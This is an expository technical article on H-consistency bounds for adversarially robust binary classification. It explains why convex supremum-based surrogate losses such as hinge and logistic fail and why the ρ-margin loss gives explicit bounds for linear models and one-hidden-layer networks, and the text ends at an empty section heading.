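# H-consistency bounds for adversarially robust linear classifiers and one-hidden-layer networks

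## Robust error, surrogate losses and restricted model classes

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels to an input, such as an image or a row of measurements. It is adversarially robust if its label stays correct when someone alters the input slightly. Accurate neural networks often lack this property. For example, a small sticker on a traffic sign may be enough to change the label. Training for robustness therefore means aiming for the correct label throughout a neighbourhood of each input.

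The natural quantity to minimise is the probability that some small perturbation causes a mistake. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that minimising it is NP-hard for most families of models. Practitioners therefore minimise a more tractable surrogate loss and hope that a model with a low surrogate loss also makes few mistakes under perturbation. Consistency theory studies when this holds.

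An H-consistency bound limits how far a model's error can exceed the lowest error in H, the family of models that the learner searches, given how far its surrogate loss exceeds the lowest surrogate loss in H. *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced these bounds. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at New York University, develops them at length, and the definitions below mostly follow it.

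### The adversarial zero-one loss

Inputs x are vectors whose p-norm ‖x‖ is at most 1. With p = 2 the norm is ordinary length, and with p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Labels y are −1 or +1. A model h gives each input a real score h(x), whose sign is the predicted label. The margin is the product y h(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The ordinary zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

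Now let an adversary replace x by any x′ within distance γ of it, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The adversarial zero-one loss is

ℓγ(h, x, y) = 1 if y h(x′) ≤ 0 for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise.

The robust error is the expected value of the adversarial loss. A score of exactly zero counts as a mistake, so a model that gives every input the score 0 has robust error 1. For example, suppose h(x) = x − 0.2 on the line, with γ = 0.1. The input x = 0.25 with label +1 has a positive score, so its ordinary loss is 0. But the adversary can move it to 0.15, where the score is −0.05, so its adversarial loss is 1.

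### Surrogate losses and their worst-case versions

A margin loss is a function Φ of the margin t = y h(x). Four margin losses recur in this subject. The values below use k = 1 for the sigmoid loss and ρ = 1 for the ρ-margin loss.

| Loss | Φ(t) | t = −3 | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max{0, 1 − t} | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−t)) | 4.40 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.45 | yes |
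| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(kt) | 2.00 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.24 | no |
| ρ-margin | min{1, max{0, 1 − t/ρ}} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | no |

All four are at least 1 when the margin is zero or negative, so each lies above the zero-one loss. Convex losses are popular mainly because they have no false local minima when the model is linear in its parameters. The drawback is that a convex loss that falls as the margin grows must keep rising as mistakes get worse, whereas the sigmoid and ρ-margin losses level off (see the column for t = −3).

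The supremum-based version of a margin loss takes its worst value over the adversary's options: the supremum of Φ(y h(x′)) over all x′ within γ of x. Since all four functions fall or stay level as t grows, the worst loss occurs at the lowest margin:

sup Φ(y h(x′)) = Φ(inf y h(x′)).

Everything then depends on one number per example, the worst-case margin. How hard that number is to find depends on the model.

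### Linear models and one-hidden-layer networks

The linear class contains the functions w·x + b with ‖w‖_q ≤ W and |b| ≤ B. Here ‖w‖_q is the dual norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1; for p = ∞ it is the sum of the absolute weights. The network class contains the functions

h(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ (wⱼ·x + b)₊, where (z)₊ = max{z, 0},

with the absolute output weights |uⱼ| summing to at most Λ, each ‖wⱼ‖_q at most W, and |b| at most B. All hidden units share the same bias b. W, B and Λ are positive constants that the designer chooses in advance.

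These constants cap the scores. At an input x, linear models can produce any score between −(W‖x‖ + B) and W‖x‖ + B. At the origin only the bias contributes, so scores there are at most B in absolute value. For networks the cap is Λ(W‖x‖ + B), which is ΛB at the origin.

For a linear model the worst-case score has a formula. A perturbation s changes the score from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·s. By Hölder's inequality, |w·s| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖s‖ ≤ γ‖w‖_q, so the score cannot fall by more than γ‖w‖_q. The adversary can achieve exactly that fall. With p = ∞, for instance, it is enough to shift every coordinate by γ in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. Hence the lowest score within distance γ of x is

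w·x + b − γ‖w‖_q.

For an input with label −1, the adversary maximizes the score, raising it to w·x + b + γ‖w‖_q. The worst-case margin is y(w·x + b) − γ‖w‖_q for both labels. For example, let w = (0.6, −0.3), b = 0.1, x = (0.5, 0.2) and γ = 0.1 in the ∞-norm, with label +1. The score is 0.34, the dual norm of w is 0.9, and the worst-case score is 0.25, which the adversary reaches at (0.4, 0.3).

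The supremum-based hinge loss of a linear model is max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + γ‖w‖_q}. It is convex in w and b, and computing it doesn't require a search over perturbations.

Networks have no such formula, because a perturbation that lowers one hidden unit's contribution to the score may raise another's. Consider a single input coordinate and two hidden units with input weights +1 and −1, a shared bias of 0.1 and output weights of ½. At x = 0 the score is 0.1. With γ = 0.05, any allowed perturbation raises one unit by as much as it lowers the other, so the score stays at 0.1. Subtracting each unit's own worst case would give 0.05, half the true value. Negative output weights add another difficulty because they make the score a difference of two convex functions, which can have several local minima over x′. Zhong therefore leaves the worst-case score of a network as an infimum over x′.

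### Risk, consistency and the minimizability gap

Write η(x) for the probability that the label is +1 given x. The conditional risk of a model at x is its expected loss there:

C(h, x) = η(x) ℓ(h, x, +1) + (1 − η(x)) ℓ(h, x, −1).

The risk R(h) is the average of the conditional risk C(h, x) over inputs. For the adversarial zero-one loss, the conditional risk is 1 − η(x) if the score is positive on the whole ball of radius γ around x, η(x) if the score is negative on the whole ball, and 1 if the score reaches zero or changes sign inside it. Both model classes contain positive and negative constant functions, so the best conditional risk at any x is min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}.

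Let R(H) be the lowest risk attainable in the class H and R(all) the lowest attainable by any measurable function, which for practical purposes means any function at all. The excess error of a model splits into two parts:

R(h) − R(all) = [R(h) − R(H)] + [R(H) − R(all)].

The first bracket is the estimation error, which better training can reduce. The second is the approximation error, which the choice of class fixes.

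A surrogate is consistent (or Bayes-consistent) for a target loss if driving the surrogate excess error to zero always drives the target excess error to zero. It is H-consistent if the same holds for estimation errors within H. These are statements about limits, and they give no figure for a model whose surrogate risk is, say, 0.02 above the best in its class. An H-consistency bound does:

target estimation error ≤ f(surrogate estimation error), for every h in H,

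where f is a non-decreasing function. The bound is distribution-independent if one f works for all distributions of the data. If f is continuous at 0 with f(0) = 0, H-consistency follows at once.

Calibration is the pointwise counterpart of consistency. A surrogate is H-calibrated if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, at every x and for every value of η(x), every model in H whose conditional surrogate risk is within δ of the best at x has a conditional target risk within ε of the best at x. For the ordinary zero-one loss and the class of all measurable functions, calibration and consistency are equivalent. For the adversarial loss, however, Awasthi and colleagues showed in 2021 that many calibrated surrogates are not H-consistent. This refuted a consistency claim for linear models that Bao, Scott and Sugiyama had published a year earlier. The calibration results in that earlier paper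 still hold, up to small differences in definition.

The obstacle is that calibration compares a model at x with the best model for x, and the best model for one input may be a poor one for its neighbour. The minimizability gap measures this conflict. With C(H, x) for the lowest conditional risk that any model in H attains at x, the gap is

M(H) = R(H) − E[C(H, x)],

where E is the average over inputs. The gap cannot be negative, since every model's conditional risk at x is at least C(H, x). Suppose now that a single model h₀ in H is best at every input at once, so that C(h₀, x) = C(H, x) for all x. Then R(H) ≤ R(h₀) = E[C(H, x)] ≤ R(H). All of these quantities must be equal, and the gap is zero.

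This happens for the ordinary zero-one loss over all measurable functions, because a model that predicts the more likely label at each x is best everywhere. An adversary can prevent it. Suppose half of the data is at x = 0 with label −1 and half is at x = 0.1 with label +1, and let γ = 0.1. At either point alone, some constant model has conditional risk 0. But the two balls of radius γ overlap, and no function can be both negative and positive in the overlap, so every model fails on at least one of the points. The lowest robust error is therefore ½, and the gap is also ½, however large the class is.

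The gap enters every bound below because averaging C(h, x) − C(H, x) over inputs gives R(h) − E[C(H, x)], which equals the estimation error plus the gap. An argument made separately at each input therefore gives a result about this sum, which is a result about the estimation error alone only when the gap is zero.

### Why the class matters without an adversary

Restricting the model class changes which surrogate losses work, even without adversarial perturbations. The best-known demonstration is *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* (Long and Servedio, 2013), which studies problems with more than two classes, where each class has a linear scoring function and the highest score decides the label. It compares a logistic loss that treats each class's score separately with the Crammer–Singer loss, a relative of the hinge loss that is zero once the correct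 class outscores every other class by at least 1. Over all functions, the logistic loss is consistent and the Crammer–Singer loss is not, which is a theoretical reason to prefer the logistic loss.

They generated data with ten classes in 100 dimensions and labelled it using linear scoring functions, so a perfect linear classifier existed. With 10,000 training examples, test accuracy averaged over five repetitions was 87.5% for the consistent loss and 94.4% for the inconsistent one.

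A second construction in the paper proves that more data would not fix the logistic loss in general. Eight points are spaced evenly around a circle, one for each of eight classes, and their probabilities alternate between 1/5 and 1/20. Linear scores can classify all eight correctly, but the linear functions that minimise the logistic loss give the frequent classes such long weight vectors that these classes outscore the rare ones at the rare classes' own points. All four rare points are misclassified, for an error of 1/5.

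The Crammer–Singer loss avoids this because scoring functions can be scaled. Multiplying a perfect set of scoring functions by a large enough constant gives almost every example a lead of more than 1, which brings the expected loss close to zero. Since the loss is never below the zero-one loss, any near-minimiser must also have an error close to zero. Long and Servedio named this property realizable H-consistency, which means H-consistency on data that some member of H classifies perfectly.

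Seven years later, Zhang and Agarwal showed in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* that the Crammer–Singer loss is calibrated on perfectly classifiable data, so its success there is less paradoxical than it looked. The logistic loss fails because of the scoring functions it is paired with. When they minimised the same loss over a class of piecewise linear scores that has the same number of parameters and yields the same linear classifiers, accuracy in a four-class example rose from 0.886 to 0.986. A surrogate loss should therefore be judged together with the class of functions over which the learner minimises it.

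Realizable H-consistency does not carry over directly to the classes defined above, because the scaling argument requires a class in which every model can be scaled up without limit, and W, B and Λ prevent this. The argument also requires a perfect classifier. Mao (2024) adds that this assumption typically fails in practice and that such guarantees are only asymptotic. H-consistency bounds require neither unlimited scaling nor a perfect classifier, and the hinge loss on linear models provides the simplest example.

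Take the ordinary zero-one loss as the target and an input x with η(x) > ½. For a score s between −1 and 1, the conditional hinge risk is

η(x)(1 − s) + (1 − η(x))(1 + s) = 1 − (2η(x) − 1)s.

The best choice in the class is the largest useful score, s = min{W‖x‖ + B, 1}. A model with the wrong sign at x has a conditional hinge risk of at least 1. Its conditional hinge risk therefore exceeds the best by at least (2η(x) − 1) min{W‖x‖ + B, 1}, and this is never less than (2η(x) − 1) min{B, 1}. The wrong sign raises the conditional zero-one risk by exactly 2η(x) − 1. The case η(x) < ½ is the mirror image. So at every input the zero-one shortfall is at most the hinge shortfall divided by min{B, 1}, and averaging over inputs gives the bound that Zhong states:

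zero-one estimation error + zero-one gap ≤ (hinge estimation error + hinge gap) / min{B, 1}.

If B = 0.25 and both gaps are zero, a hinge estimation error of 0.02 guarantees a zero-one estimation error of at most 0.08. If B is at least 1, this bound drops to 0.02.

The factor 1/B is tight. If all the data lie at the origin, with η = 0.9 and B = 0.25, only the bias affects the score. The best linear model has b = 0.25, with hinge risk 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8 and zero-one error 0.1. A model with a tiny negative bias has hinge risk of about 1 and zero-one error 0.9. The zero-one difference of 0.8 is therefore about four times the hinge difference of 0.2, which matches 1/B = 4. The gaps are zero because, with a single input, the best model for that input is also the best model overall.

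In the same example, the classical excess error bound for the hinge loss, which compares a model with all measurable functions, is loose. It limits the zero-one excess error to at most the hinge excess error. Without the restriction on b, the best score at the origin is 1 and the lowest hinge risk is 0.2. The best linear model has a hinge risk of 0.8, so its hinge excess error is 0.6, and the classical bound allows it a zero-one excess error of up to 0.6. Its true zero-one excess error is zero, and the class-specific bound gives zero because the model's hinge estimation error is zero. For B ≥ 1, the hinge gap equals the hinge approximation error and the two bounds coincide.

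Without an adversary, the hinge loss is an acceptable surrogate for linear models, and a small B only weakens the guarantee. For the adversarial zero-one loss, however, Awasthi and colleagues found in 2022 that with the linear and network classes, the supremum-based hinge loss has no useful bound that holds for all distributions, while the supremum-based ρ-margin loss has an explicit one. Other analyses study the same losses over all measurable functions, without W, B or Λ. The two approaches differ on how much the minimizability gap matters and when a convex loss is safe to use. Which surrogates are acceptable for robust classification, and does the answer depend on the class of models?

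## How a class-specific bound is built, and which losses it rules out

The hinge bound for ordinary classification came from comparing two losses at a single input and then averaging over inputs. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022) turned these two steps into a general method and applied it to the adversarial loss in *H-Consistency Estimation Error of Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, the preprint of their paper on H-consistency bounds. The averaging step stays the same, but the comparison at a single input changes a great deal because an adversary gives the classifier another way to fail.

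### The cost of a mistake at one input

Fix a model h and an input x. Let L and U be the lowest and highest scores that h gives to points within distance γ of x. The adversarial conditional risk then has three cases: L > 0, U < 0, and L ≤ 0 ≤ U. In the third case, h straddles zero.

The conditional regret of h at x is C(h, x) − C(H, x), the amount by which its conditional risk exceeds the lowest that any model in H attains at x. For the adversarial loss, it has a simple form when the class is symmetric, meaning that −h belongs to H whenever h does. The linear class is symmetric because flipping the signs of w and b negates h, and the network class is symmetric because flipping the signs of the output weights does the same. The table covers η ≥ ½, where the label +1 is at least as likely as −1. The case η < ½ is the same with the labels swapped.

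| Scores in the ball | Conditional risk | Regret | Regret at η = 0.9 | Regret at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positive (robustly right) | 1 − η | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All negative (robustly wrong) | η | 2η − 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Straddling zero | 1 | η | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Ordinary classification has only the right and wrong rows, and there the regret falls to zero as the label approaches a coin flip, because neither guess is then better than the other. A straddling model's regret is always at least ½, because even on a coin flip it errs every time, while a model that predicts one label throughout the ball errs half the time.

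The table has one exception, which is an input where every model in the class straddles zero. This happens for linear models without a bias term when the input is within γ of the origin. The ball around the input then contains the origin, where every such model scores 0, so all of them have conditional risk 1 and regret 0. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, call an input distinguishing if some model is positive on its whole ball and another is negative on it. A class with at least one distinguishing input is regular for adversarial calibration. If a symmetric class has none, every surrogate is calibrated for it, but only because all its models are equally bad. Every input is distinguishing for the linear and network classes because they contain constant functions.

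### From one input to the whole distribution

The general theorem applies to any pair of target and surrogate losses. It requires a convex function Ψ with Ψ(0) = 0 such that, for every h in H and every x,

Ψ(target regret of h at x) ≤ surrogate regret of h at x.

So Ψ sets a minimum price: a model can't have a target regret of t at an input without paying a surrogate regret of at least Ψ(t) there. The conclusion is that every h in H satisfies

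Ψ(target estimation error + target gap) ≤ surrogate estimation error + surrogate gap.

The proof takes three lines. As before, the average regret is the estimation error plus the gap. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Hence

Ψ(E[target regret]) ≤ E[Ψ(target regret)] ≤ E[surrogate regret],

where the last step applies the price at each input separately.

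Suppose Ψ(t) = t²/2, and two equally likely inputs have target regrets of 0 and 0.8. The average regret is 0.4, so Ψ of the average is 0.08, while the average of Ψ over the two inputs is 0.16. The average surrogate regret must therefore be at least 0.16, but the theorem guarantees only 0.08. This weaker bound is still valid, and the two values are equal when the regret is the same at every input. If Ψ were concave, like the square root, the inequality between them would reverse and the argument would fail.

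This choice of Ψ is valid for the logistic loss when the target is the ordinary zero-one loss and H contains all measurable functions. Both gaps are then zero, so half the square of the zero-one excess error is at most the logistic excess error. For example, if the logistic excess error is 0.02, the zero-one excess error is at most 0.2. Statisticians knew this bound long before 2022, and Awasthi and colleagues recover it as a special case. The ordinary hinge bound for linear models is another special case, with Ψ(t) = min{B, 1} t.

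When Ψ is increasing, inverting it gives a bound on the target estimation error itself:

target estimation error ≤ Ψ⁻¹(surrogate estimation error + surrogate gap) − target gap.

A larger surrogate gap weakens the guarantee, and a larger target gap strengthens it. For example, with Ψ(t) = t, a surrogate estimation error of 0.02, a surrogate gap of 0.10 and a target gap of 0.05, the target estimation error is at most 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.07. In practice nobody can do this calculation exactly. Awasthi and colleagues describe the gap as something "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". It depends on the hypothesis class and the distribution, so further training doesn't change it.

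The original theorem also lets us ignore target regrets up to a tolerance ε by adding a term to the bound. Everything that follows takes ε = 0.

For the adversarial loss, the table of regrets splits the requirement on Ψ into two. Let t be the probability of the more likely label, so that t lies between ½ and 1. At every distinguishing input, and for every such t, Ψ must satisfy

Ψ(t) ≤ surrogate regret of every straddling model,

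Ψ(2t − 1) ≤ surrogate regret of every robustly wrong model.

A robustly correct model adds no condition because its target regret is zero, and the same is true of inputs at which all models straddle zero. Since the two conditions cover all inputs and all label probabilities, a Ψ that meets them gives a bound for every distribution.

### The largest possible price

A larger Ψ gives a stronger bound, and the two conditions suggest how large Ψ can be. For t between ½ and 1, let T₁(t) be the smallest surrogate regret (strictly, the infimum) that any straddling model can have at any distinguishing input when the more likely label has probability t. A straddling model always has a target regret of at least ½, so for t below ½ we define T₁ as the straight line from T₁(0) = 0 to T₁(½).

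Let T₂(t) be the smallest surrogate regret of any robustly wrong model when the more likely label has probability (1 + t)/2. At that probability a robustly wrong model has a target regret of exactly t, so T₂ covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The adversarial error transformation is the smaller of the two:

T(t) = min{T₁(t), T₂(t)}.

If T is convex, it can serve as Ψ. Otherwise, any convex function that lies below T and is zero at zero gives a valid but weaker bound.

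The supremum-based ρ-margin loss illustrates the calculation. Assume that for every input, some model scores at least ρ on the whole perturbation ball around it. By symmetry, another model scores at most −ρ on that ball. Suppose the more likely label is +1, with probability t.

- A model that scores at least ρ on the ball has loss 0 if the label is +1 and loss 1 otherwise. Its conditional risk is 1 − t, and no model does better.
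- A straddling model has a worst-case margin of zero or less under either label. Its loss is 1 both times, so its conditional risk is 1 and its regret is t.
- A robustly wrong model has loss 1 on the likely label, so its conditional risk is at least t. A score of −ρ or lower attains this value, which gives a regret of 2t − 1.

The surrogate regrets match the adversarial ones exactly. So T₁(t) = t and T₂(t) = t, and the bound has no multiplying constant at all:

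robust estimation error + robust gap ≤ ρ-margin estimation error + ρ-margin gap.

When W, B and Λ are too small for scores to reach ρ, T has a smaller slope, and a constant factor greater than 1 appears on the right side of the bound.

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that T can't be improved if the class is symmetric, T is convex and T₂ never exceeds T₁. In that case, for every t between 0 and 1 and every δ > 0, some distribution and some model in H make the robust estimation error plus its gap exactly t, and the surrogate estimation error plus its gap between T(t) and T(t) + δ. Any function that is larger than T somewhere would therefore fail as a bound for some distribution.

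The construction puts all the data at a single input x₀ and gives the label +1 probability (1 + t)/2. By the definition of T₂, one can choose x₀ and a model that is negative on the whole ball around x₀ and whose surrogate regret is within δ of T₂(t). The model's target regret is t. With only one input, every gap is zero, so the estimation errors equal the regrets.

For the ρ-margin loss with t = 0.4, the label +1 has probability 0.7 and the model is the constant −ρ. The model's robust error and ρ-margin risk are both 0.7, and the lowest attainable value of each is 0.3. Each exceeds its minimum by 0.4, so the bound holds with equality.

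The condition T₂ ≤ T₁ matters because a single input can't produce a straddling regret between 0 and ½. T₁ is a straight-line interpolation between those values, so the construction would not reach it there. Awasthi and colleagues therefore call their bounds "tight, modulo a convexity assumption" in the abstract of the published paper. Tightness here refers to the worst distribution for each t, so the same bound may be quite loose on a particular data set.

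### One coin flip is enough to defeat the convex losses

Convex losses fail this test, and the counterexample is very small. Let Φ be convex and non-increasing, like the hinge and logistic losses. Let H contain the zero function and have at least one distinguishing input x₀. Awasthi and colleagues prove that if a non-decreasing function f satisfies

robust estimation error ≤ f(surrogate estimation error)

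for every model in H and every distribution, then f is at least ½ everywhere.

The proof uses a distribution that puts all the data at x₀ and gives each label probability ½. A model's robust error is then ½ if its scores keep one sign on the ball around x₀, and 1 if they reach zero or change sign. Since x₀ is distinguishing, the class contains models that attain ½. The zero function has robust error 1, so its robust estimation error is ½.

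The surrogate risk of any model at x₀ is ½Φ(L) + ½Φ(−U), because the worst-case margin is L when the label is +1 and −U when it is −1. Two inequalities bound it from below:

½Φ(L) + ½Φ(−U) ≥ Φ((L − U)/2) ≥ Φ(0).

The left inequality follows from the convexity of Φ. The right one holds because L ≤ U, so (L − U)/2 ≤ 0, and Φ is non-increasing. The zero function has surrogate risk Φ(0), so it minimises the surrogate risk and its surrogate estimation error is 0. The bound would then require f(0) ≥ ½, and since f is non-decreasing, f(t) ≥ ½ for every t ≥ 0.

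The supremum-based sigmoid loss isn't convex, but it fails on the same data. For every t, its values at t and −t add up to 2. Since U ≥ L, replacing Φ(L) by Φ(U) can only lower the risk, so

½Φ(L) + ½Φ(−U) ≥ ½Φ(U) + ½Φ(−U) = 1,

and the zero function attains 1. The same argument excludes every non-increasing loss for which Φ(t) + Φ(−t) is constant.

The next table gives the risk of a constant model with score c on the coin-flip input, using k = 1 for the sigmoid loss and ρ = 1 for the ρ-margin loss.

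| Loss | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial zero-one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Logistic | 1 | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.63 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The logistic loss fails in a worse way than the hinge and sigmoid losses. Its only minimiser has score 0 on the whole ball, so accurate training leads to the least robust model available. With the other two losses, the zero function ties with robust models such as c = 1. A learner might find one of those robust models, but a guarantee for every near-minimiser must also cover the zero function.

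A value of ½ makes the bound useless. The less common label has probability at most ½, so a constant model that always predicts the more common label has robust error at most ½. Its estimation error is therefore also at most ½, and it needs no training beyond finding out which label is more common.

The result does not depend on the convention that a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. Let x₀ = 0 on the real line, with γ = 0.1 and h(x) = 0.01x. The scores in the ball run from −0.001 to 0.001, so the adversary can produce the wrong sign for either label and the robust error is 1. The supremum-based hinge risk is 1.001, which is 0.001 above the minimum. Smaller slopes bring the risk arbitrarily close to the minimum.

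Removing the zero function from the class doesn't help either. Awasthi and colleagues consider linear models w·x with ‖w‖ fixed at 1 in the 2-norm, a class that excludes the zero function. At an input x farther than γ from the origin, the scores in the γ-ball around x range from w·x − γ to w·x + γ. If both labels are equally likely at x, convexity makes the surrogate risk at least Φ(−γ). In two or more dimensions, a weight vector perpendicular to x attains this minimum, and its scores in the ball range from −γ to γ, on both sides of zero.

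Convex margin losses fail even without the supremum over perturbations. When both labels are equally likely at x₀, a convex margin loss Φ of the unperturbed score has a risk of at least Φ(0), and any model with score 0 at x₀ attains this minimum. The same 2021 analysis shows that no convex margin loss is calibrated for the adversarial loss if some model scores zero at a distinguishing input.

Minimizability gaps make some bounds hold for other surrogates, but they don't help the convex losses. On a single input both gaps are zero, so adding them to the two sides changes nothing. The same is true for any distribution of inputs if every label is a fair coin flip. In the linear and network classes, the zero function then minimises the convex surrogate at every input, and a positive constant minimises the robust error at every input, so both gaps are zero. The zero function still has a robust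 error of 1, although ½ is attainable.

The error transformation gives the damage for the hinge loss exactly. Take any symmetric class that contains the constants between −1 and 1. When the likelier label has probability t, the best conditional hinge risk is 2(1 − t), which the constant 1 attains (assuming +1 is the likelier label). The zero function has risk 1, the lowest possible for a straddling model, so its regret is 2t − 1. Thus T₁(t) = 2t − 1 for t ≥ ½, and T₁ is zero for smaller t. A robustly wrong model can also come arbitrarily close to a risk of 1, which gives T₂(t) = t. The smaller of the two functions is T(t) = max{0, 2t − 1}, and the general theorem yields

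robust estimation error + robust gap ≤ ½ + ½(hinge estimation error + hinge gap).

If the hinge terms on the right-hand side add up to 0.02, the limit is 0.51. The corresponding ρ-margin bound, for a class that can reach scores of ρ, gives a limit of 0.02.

Much of this was known before 2022 in terms of calibration. Awasthi and colleagues proved in 2021 that supremum-based convex losses are not calibrated for classes that contain the zero function and for which every input is distinguishing. Their definition of calibration required a single δ for all inputs and label probabilities. *A Finer Calibration Analysis* proves the stronger result that calibration fails even if δ may depend on both, and it needs only one distinguishing input. Applying a bound whose f is continuous and zero at zero to single-point distributions shows that the bound would imply calibration. These results therefore already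 excluded such bounds for convex losses. The 2022 theorem adds the figure of ½ and extends the conclusion to the sigmoid loss.

Adversarial training usually minimises a supremum-based convex surrogate, and Awasthi and colleagues conclude that such losses cannot have any useful H-consistency guarantee. This is correct for guarantees that cover every distribution, but the counterexample needs labels that are close to random, and the increase in robust error is proportional to how many there are. Suppose a tenth of the inputs have coin-flip labels and lie well apart from the rest, and the class is flexible enough to set its scores there separately. A minimiser of the logistic loss then scores 0 on that tenth, which adds 0.05 to the robust error. If no label is close to a coin flip, the counterexample no longer applies, and under a suitable noise condition convex losses regain a guarantee.

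For the same reason, one suggestion in the 2021 calibration paper goes further than the theorem supports. Awasthi and colleagues write there that the lack of a principled surrogate may explain why networks are much less accurate under attack than on unperturbed data. This is possible, but the coin-flip example can account for little of the difference on data whose labels are rarely ambiguous.

### Why the ρ-margin loss escapes

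On the coin-flip input, the zero function has a ρ-margin risk of 1, since its margin is 0 under both labels. A model that scores at least ρ on the whole ball has loss 0 for one label and loss 1 for the other, so its risk is ½. The two models' surrogate risks therefore differ by ½, as do their adversarial risks.

The explanation is the size of the loss on a confident mistake. When both labels are equally likely, a model that commits to one has a score of c half the time, when it is right, and −c the other half. If the loss at c is zero, committing gives a lower expected loss than a score of zero only when the loss at −c is less than twice the loss at 0. The ρ-margin loss meets this condition because it is the same at −c as at 0. No convex loss can meet it, because the value at 0 can't exceed the average of the values at c and −c.

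So a loss can be bounded and still fail. The hinge loss capped at 2 equals 2 for margins below −1, falls linearly to 0 at margin 1, and stays there. It is bounded and non-convex, but its values at t and −t always sum to 2, so it fails for the same reason as the sigmoid loss. Capping the hinge loss at 1 instead gives the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1, which passes.

In 2020, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama identified losses of the right general shape. They called a loss Φ quasi-concave even if the sum Φ(t) + Φ(−t) is quasi-concave, meaning that it never falls and then rises as t increases. For the ρ-margin loss, the sum peaks at 2 when t = 0 and falls to 1 once |t| reaches ρ. For the sigmoid loss, the sum is constant, which satisfies the definition but gives no advantage to a confident score. Awasthi and colleagues proved that the supremum-based ρ-margin loss is calibrated for every symmetric class, without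 requiring unlimited output weights as they had for networks in their earlier paper.

Although the ρ-margin loss is calibrated, it is not consistent on every distribution. For linear models w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, Awasthi and colleagues proved that no supremum-based loss built from a continuous, non-increasing Φ is H-consistent without assumptions on the data, and this includes the ρ-margin loss. The distribution in their proof lies on the unit disk. Each point gets the label that a linear classifier w* assigns to it, and the label then flips with a deliberately asymmetric probability. The classifier w* still has the lowest robust error in the class, but minimising a continuous surrogate leads to a classifier far from it.

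A bound that contains minimizability gaps can hold when the surrogate estimation error goes to zero and the robust estimation error doesn't, but only if the surrogate gap is positive. *A Finer Calibration Analysis* rules out this case in its consistency result for the ρ-margin loss by assuming that some models in the class have robust error arbitrarily close to zero, and that some model attains the lowest ordinary ρ-margin risk possible for any function. The 2022 bound keeps the gap in the formula instead of making these assumptions, so it also applies to noisy data that no model in the class fits perfectly. Its value on such data depends on the size of the gap.

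The ρ-margin loss can also be hard to optimise. It equals 1 whenever the worst-case margin is zero or negative, so its gradient is zero on examples the model gets clearly wrong, and those examples contribute nothing to gradient-based training. The bound doesn't account for how hard it is to reach a small surrogate estimation error. In their conference talk, Awasthi and colleagues listed the trade-off between optimisation and H-consistency bounds as a direction for future work.

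## The bounds for linear models and one-hidden-layer networks

When limits on the weights and bias keep worst-case scores below ρ, the ρ-margin bound gains a factor greater than 1. Awasthi et al. (2022) calculated this factor for both model classes.

### The linear class

The lowest score that a linear model gives to points within γ of x is w·x + b − γ‖w‖_q. Let s(x) be the largest value this lowest score can take as w and b vary within their limits. By Hölder's inequality, w·x is at most ‖w‖_q‖x‖, so the lowest score is at most

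b + ‖w‖_q (‖x‖ − γ).

If x is farther than γ from the origin, the best model has the largest permitted weights, in the direction that makes w·x as large as possible. If x is within γ of the origin, the second term can't be positive, so the best choice is w = 0. In both cases b = B is best, which gives

s(x) = B + W max{‖x‖ − γ, 0}.

The lowest score in the ball therefore ranges from −(W‖x‖ + γW + B) to s(x). Flipping the signs of w and b shows that the highest score ranges from −s(x) to W‖x‖ + γW + B.

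Let +1 be the more likely label at x, with probability t, and let m(x) = min{s(x), ρ}/ρ. The smallest ρ-margin loss any model can have at x is 1 − m(x). A robustly right model has loss 1 when the label is −1 and at least 1 − m(x) when the label is +1, so its conditional risk is at least t(1 − m(x)) + (1 − t) = 1 − t m(x). The other two cases work the same way.

| Scores in the ball | Lowest conditional ρ-margin risk | Lowest regret |
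|---|---|---|
| All positive (robustly right) | 1 − t m(x) | 0 |
| All negative (robustly wrong) | 1 − (1 − t) m(x) | (2t − 1) m(x) |
| Straddling zero | 1 | t m(x) |

The adversarial regrets in these three cases are 0, 2t − 1 and t. The surrogate regrets are the same numbers multiplied by m(x), so the price of a mistake is lowest where m(x) is smallest. That happens at inputs within γ of the origin, where s(x) = B. Hence

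T₁(t) = T₂(t) = t · min{B, ρ}/ρ.

This function is a straight line through zero, so it is convex and can serve as Ψ. Inverting it gives the bound for every linear model in the class and every distribution:

robust estimation error ≤ (ρ / min{B, ρ}) × (ρ-margin estimation error + ρ-margin gap) − robust gap.

When ρ = 1, the factor is 1 for B = 2, rises to 2 for B = 0.5, and reaches 10 for B = 0.1. If the ρ-margin estimation error and gap add up to 0.02, the robust estimation error is at most 0.02, 0.04 or 0.20 respectively, minus the robust gap. Because the factor also multiplies the surrogate gap, a gap of 0.1 makes the bound useless when B = 0.1.

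The factor does not depend on W or γ, and Awasthi and colleagues obtain the same factor for the ordinary ρ-margin loss with no adversary. The two factors match because the least favourable inputs are near the origin, where the best model is a constant, and perturbing the input does not change a constant model's score. The perturbation size affects the bound only through the risks and the gaps.

### Why a small bias limit is costly

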